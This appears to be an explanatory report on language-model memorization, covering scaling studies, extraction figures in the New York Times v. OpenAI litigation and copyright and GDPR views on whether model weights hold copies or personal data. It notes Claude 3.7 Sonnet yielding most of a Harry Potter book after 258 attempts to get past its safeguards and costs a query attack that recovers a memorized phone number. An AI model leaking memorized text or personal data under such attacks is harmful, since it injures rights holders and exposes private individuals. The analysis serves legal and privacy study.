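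In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data to measure how fast memorization grows with model size. They excluded passages that a model could already complete before fine-tuning. Depending on the type of text, the share memorized grew as N^0.39 to N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters. At these rates, the largest model, with 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, would memorize about 4 to 16 times as much. These exponents overlap with those from the 2023 counts, even though the tests were different.

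The type of text can matter even more than model size. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, it memorized 0.015% of general web passages and 4.6% of Enron emails, about 300 times the rate for web passages.

The largest Qwen model also memorized between 93 and 95% of the passages that the smallest one memorized. A developer can therefore use a small model to find some of the text that a larger one will memorize, but at the measured growth rates, this would miss about three quarters or more of that text.

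Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a text, which could put rare personal data at greater risk. Nguyen and colleagues found this even with random sequences of zeros and ones, so the effect does not depend on a better grasp of language. Models that had already memorized many sequences learned new ones faster, and the largest one-layer model memorized some sequences after training on them once. That model had only 57 million parameters, so the result does not show how often a commercial model would memorize text from a single exposure.

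Keeping repetition equal is difficult when models differ in ability. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, increasingly affect training the way exact copies do. The same dataset can therefore contain more effective repetition for a larger model than for a smaller one.

These comparisons also leave out the refusals and output filters of commercial products, so a larger model with strong safeguards may reveal less training data to an ordinary user than a smaller model without them.

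## The estimates in court and in data protection, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers now argue over how much training text ordinary ChatGPT users see and how much a determined tester can extract. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build their products. Other news publishers filed their own suits, and Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the cases together in a federal court in New York. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, by OpenAI's count, the publishers claim 10.8 million works and the publishers' experts believe OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of them. The Times alone claims 6.03 million.

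OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Extraction figures are mainly relevant to the last two.

### What the experts on each side found

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial. The results below come from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), so the publishers' figures are given as OpenAI, their opponent, reported them.

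| Whose experts | What they examined | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
| The publishers' | ChatGPT conversations | copies in 0.000002% to 0.00011%, depending on the publisher |
| OpenAI's | over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | no copies |
| OpenAI's | over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | 2.3% of each work on average |
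| Those of The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | partial text from fewer than 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of each of those on average |

In the parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of conversations reproduced text from the authors' books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

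These figures measure something different from the research in earlier sections. According to OpenAI, the longest verbatim passages in the news logs are 29 and 43 words. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, so the 29-word passage would not count as extraction. The number is larger under a looser standard. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) states that the publishers had conceded that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim. That is 8 to 50 times as many as the 24, although the estimate dates from before OpenAI handed over the logs.

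The publishers' experts also must have searched more than the 20 million conversations, because the lowest rate in the table, 0.000002%, would be less than half a conversation in 20 million. PPC Land reports 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, a rate of 0.6 per million. The extra 88 million match the number of logs in a March 2026 court order. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), those logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copies of books and news articles.

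If the 24 copies are among the 68, the 88 million older conversations contained only 44, or 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the 20 million, even though the older conversations had no filter. The experts may have searched the two sets differently. Another possible reason is that the 20 million include conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, while the publishers say that the older ones do not. ChatGPT can copy from a fetched page without having memorized it, as Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) points out, so some of the 24 copies may not have come from training data.

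### The publishers' objections to the sample

In July 2026, two months before OpenAI filed its figures, the publishers moved for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to find that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles.

The publishers had originally requested 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They say OpenAI deleted 5% of the conversations selected for the smaller sample and replaced them with others, then replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error, for a total of about 10%. OpenAI's first version of the sample also contained 19 billion redactions, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called it "unusable". A version from January 2026 has fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hides some of their names and web domains.

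OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

The 2 million replaced conversations, a tenth of the sample, are unlikely to have made a common event look very rare. Suppose all 24 copies came from the 18 million original conversations, a rate of 1.3 per million. If the replaced conversations had contained copies ten times as often, the full sample would have held about 51, and the overall rate would have roughly doubled. For the overall rate to reach 1 in 10,000, the replaced conversations would have needed a rate about 740 times that of the others.

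The redactions could matter more because they affect the whole sample. If a tool blanks out one name in the middle of a 40-word copy, a search for long exact matches finds two short fragments instead. OpenAI made the redactions to protect its users' privacy, but they also made it harder to measure the copying of other people's data.

The court has not decided which side is right. On October 23, OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in a brief opposing the publishers' own motion, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers asked Stein the same day not to find fair use. The ruling was still pending on November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about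 the New York Times’ lawsuit* still listed no ruling in late November. The publishers have put off asking for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs until the court rules on sanctions.

### What 24 copies in 20 million conversations can show

If copies occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For an observed count of 24, the 95% interval runs from 15.4 to 35.7. Dividing by 20 million gives

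0.8 to 1.8 copies per million conversations

The publishers say that OpenAI has compressed "tens of billions" of consumer conversations since The Times sued. At this rate, which looks negligible as a percentage, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies, with an interval of 7,700 to 17,900. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce roughly 800 to 1,800 copies a week. The weekly figure is only a rough guide to scale, since newer models and filters may have changed the rate.

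The interval is too narrow if copies come in clusters. If the 24 copies came from eight users who each obtained three, the sample would contain only eight independent events, and the interval would widen to between 0.5 and 2.4 copies per million.

The rate also does not show how many different articles ChatGPT can reproduce. Twenty-four copies of one famous article would give the same rate as single copies of 24 different articles, but the second result would suggest that ChatGPT can reproduce far more articles that have not yet appeared in its outputs.

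### What no copies in 68,000 outputs can show

When a test finds nothing, statisticians often use the rule of three to set an upper limit. If each of n independent outputs has a probability p of containing a copy, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 68,000 outputs, the limit is 0.0044%, or 44 per million, which is 37 times the rate in the conversation logs. If the prompts had produced copies as often as ordinary conversations did, OpenAI's expert would still have had a 92% chance of finding none. The result rules out frequent copying in response to such prompts, but the test was too small to detect a rate as low as the one in the logs.

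Even the limit of 44 per million assumes that the outputs are independent. The expert obtained about 96 outputs for each of the 710 works, and if a model has not memorized a work, all 96 attempts to extract it will fail. In the extreme case where the attempts on each work either all succeed or all fail, the sample contains 710 independent observations, not 68,000. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.42% of works, so these prompts could extract text from as many as 46,000 of the 10.8 million works.

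### What 250 million prompts can show

The publishers' experts used 250 million prompts but may have tested each article only lightly. If they divided the prompts evenly among the 10.8 million articles, each received about 23. A passage with a 1% chance of appearing per query has a 79% chance of not appearing in 23 queries. The experts may instead have tested fewer articles more thoroughly and skipped the rest. Either way, an attacker might be able to partly extract more than 2.6% of the articles.

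OpenAI's own adversarial test used about 495 prompts per work and recovered an average of 2.3% of each. The publishers' test recovered less than 4.4% of fewer than 2.6% of the works, which is at most about 0.11% of all the text if the articles are of similar length. So OpenAI's expert recovered about 20 times as large a share of the text with about 21 times as many prompts per work. These ratios are probably close by luck, since the models, prompts and counting rules may all have differed. But they show that comparing the two tests by total prompts is misleading.

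The 19 works in OpenAI's test are also weak evidence about the publishers' articles as a whole. The expert chose one from each of 19 outlets, so The Times supplied about 5% of the sample, although it owns 56% of the claimed works. Even in a random sample of 19, a type of article that made up 5% of the total would be absent 38% of the time.

The limit also depends on which works are counted. A model is much less likely to reproduce articles it was not trained on, and according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the training data. If all the partial copies came from those 6.3 million, the limit would rise from 2.6% to about 4.5%.

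Averages hide the most serious cases here, as they did with books. A recovered share of 4.4% could mean that a model reproduced about 35 words of every 800-word article, or that it reproduced 4% of the articles in full and 0.4% of each of the others. OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that researchers could obtain in the *Google Books* case, which Google won. But courts judge copyright infringement work by work, and an average over many articles doesn't show how much of the worst-affected article a model reproduced.

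### Ordinary use and adversarial totals

The conversation logs measure how often copies reach users, while the adversarial tests measure what a model can be made to reproduce. Neither can replace the other. Suppose one model has memorized a single article and returns it in 1.2 of every million ordinary conversations, while another has memorized 100,000 articles and returns each in 1.2 of every 100 billion. Users would receive a copied article equally often from both, but an attacker with good prompts could extract 100,000 times as many articles from the second.

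OpenAI's two tests on randomly chosen works and the publishers' test show a similar gap in practice. If the publishers' experts obtained partial text from close to 2.6% of the works, a random sample of 710 should contain about 18 such works, but the prompts in OpenAI's study of 710 works extracted nothing. The publishers also used non-public models and special settings, so the different prompts may not account for the whole difference.

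A filter can also lower the rate in the logs without removing anything from the weights, so low rates are very weak evidence that the model doesn't contain the articles. The logs are the better evidence on whether ChatGPT draws readers away from news sites by giving them copies.

### When a model itself is a copy

Most copyright suits over language models concern the copies developers make for training or the copies that appear in outputs. The weights themselves may also be a copy of whatever the model has memorized, but Lemley and Cooper report that American courts have not yet addressed this question.

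Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that such a model is a copy in the legal sense. On their definition, a model has memorized a text if someone can use the model, by any means, to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the text. Because the effort required hardly matters on this view, the most relevant measurement is the one that allowed the most queries, 3 × 10^21 per passage, and found 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B.

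Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a more practical approach and conclude that a copy of a work exists only if it is "straightforward to extract". They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley discloses that he once represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

Under this test, the outcome could depend on the query budget. At 100,000 queries per passage, the recovered share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3%, and even making that many queries seems far from straightforward. The case for calling the model a copy is much stronger for the first Harry Potter book, which the same model reproduced almost perfectly in one run from the book's opening words. So a model could count as a copy of one book but not of another, even though it had trained on both.

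The test would still need a rule for what counts as effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced most of *Harry Potter* for about $120, but only after 258 attempts to get past its safeguards. A court could look at the price, the number of attempts or the skill involved, and might reach a different answer with each. It would also have to decide whether the search for good settings counts as effort. If getting past safeguards counts, the same weights might be a copy when anyone can download them but not when a company offers them behind a filter.

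European courts have split on whether a model can be a copy of works it was trained on. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organization, against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had also reproduced in its outputs. Simple prompts were enough to obtain the lyrics, so the case did not test how much effort extraction could take before a model no longer counted as containing a copy. The judgment was open to appeal. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Lemley and Cooper treat the two decisions as opposite answers to the same question, though one concerned famous lyrics and the other an image model.

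The American rulings that OpenAI relies on give little guidance on how much copying is too much. In June 2025, two judges in California found that training on books was fair use on the evidence before them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert had found that its Llama models would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with adversarial prompts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the model had memorized the books. He could therefore rule on the training without deciding how hard it would be to extract a book.

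The 50-word limit in *Kadrey* applies to a single passage, while coverage in the book-extraction research combines many. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the *Kadrey* plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, was 14.3%, but that figure combines separate 50-token passages, each shorter than 50 words and each prompted with its own true prefix. A model could therefore pass Meta's test on every attempt and still have memorized a substantial part of a book. A court needs the combined figure to judge how much of the book is in the weights, and the longest passage to judge what a reader can obtain in a single answer.

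Courts could treat copying from fetched pages differently from training. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argues that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

### When a model contains personal data

European data protection law also takes the attacker's effort into account. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time required. If a model's weights count as personal data, its developer needs a legal basis for holding them, and people have rights such as access and erasure.

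The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this standard to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, given the means reasonably likely to be used, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators are to decide case by case and can consider evidence such as how well the model has resisted extraction attacks. They should also consider who has access, since a model on a company's internal network faces fewer attackers than one that anyone can download.

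The Hamburg data protection authority had taken a very different position in a discussion paper that July. It argued that language models do not store personal data, because their weights contain statistical relationships between fragments of words and not identifiable records. On this view, storing a model does not count as processing personal data, although handling a system's inputs and outputs can. People would direct requests for access or erasure at the inputs and outputs, not at the weights.

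The extraction results are hard to reconcile with Hamburg's general rule. A model can write out a full name and phone number using only fragments of words, and the 2023 attack obtained real contact details from ChatGPT on a budget of $200. That budget and some technical skill are well within the means reasonably likely to be used. The Board's test can accommodate such results and still allows a developer to show that a particular model is anonymous, but it does not set a budget at which extraction becomes unlikely enough.

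The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, has also been working on guidance. Rijo describes a draft expert report on privacy and AI chatbots that was due for adoption in November 2026. The draft cites a study in which trigger words made a model reveal memorized data up to 164 times as often as a neutral word did, and in which extracting email signatures cost about $200. These figures appear to come from the research on ChatGPT. If so, the $200 covered more than 10,000 strings of many kinds, and the cost per email signature was much lower than the draft suggests.

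Even when the average rate of memorization is tiny, the risk to some people can be high. Suppose a training set mentions 100 million people and a model has memorized the phone numbers of 1,000 of them. The rate is 0.001%, but the risk falls entirely on those 1,000. If an attacker knows the text that comes before one of the numbers, and the model has a 1% chance of completing it correctly on each query, 230 queries give a 90% chance of producing the number at least once. At 100 tokens per query and the $0.002 per 1,000 tokens that OpenAI charged in 2023, the attack costs about five cents. The attacker can then call the likely numbers to check them.

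The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that a model is anonymous by testing a sample. If a developer tests 10,000 randomly chosen people and extracts nothing about any of them, the extraction rate could still be as high as 0.03% under the rule of three, or 30,000 people out of 100 million. This limit also applies only to the attack and budget the developer used, so it might not hold for a better prompt. For data that is not repeated too often, a differential privacy guarantee would be stronger evidence.
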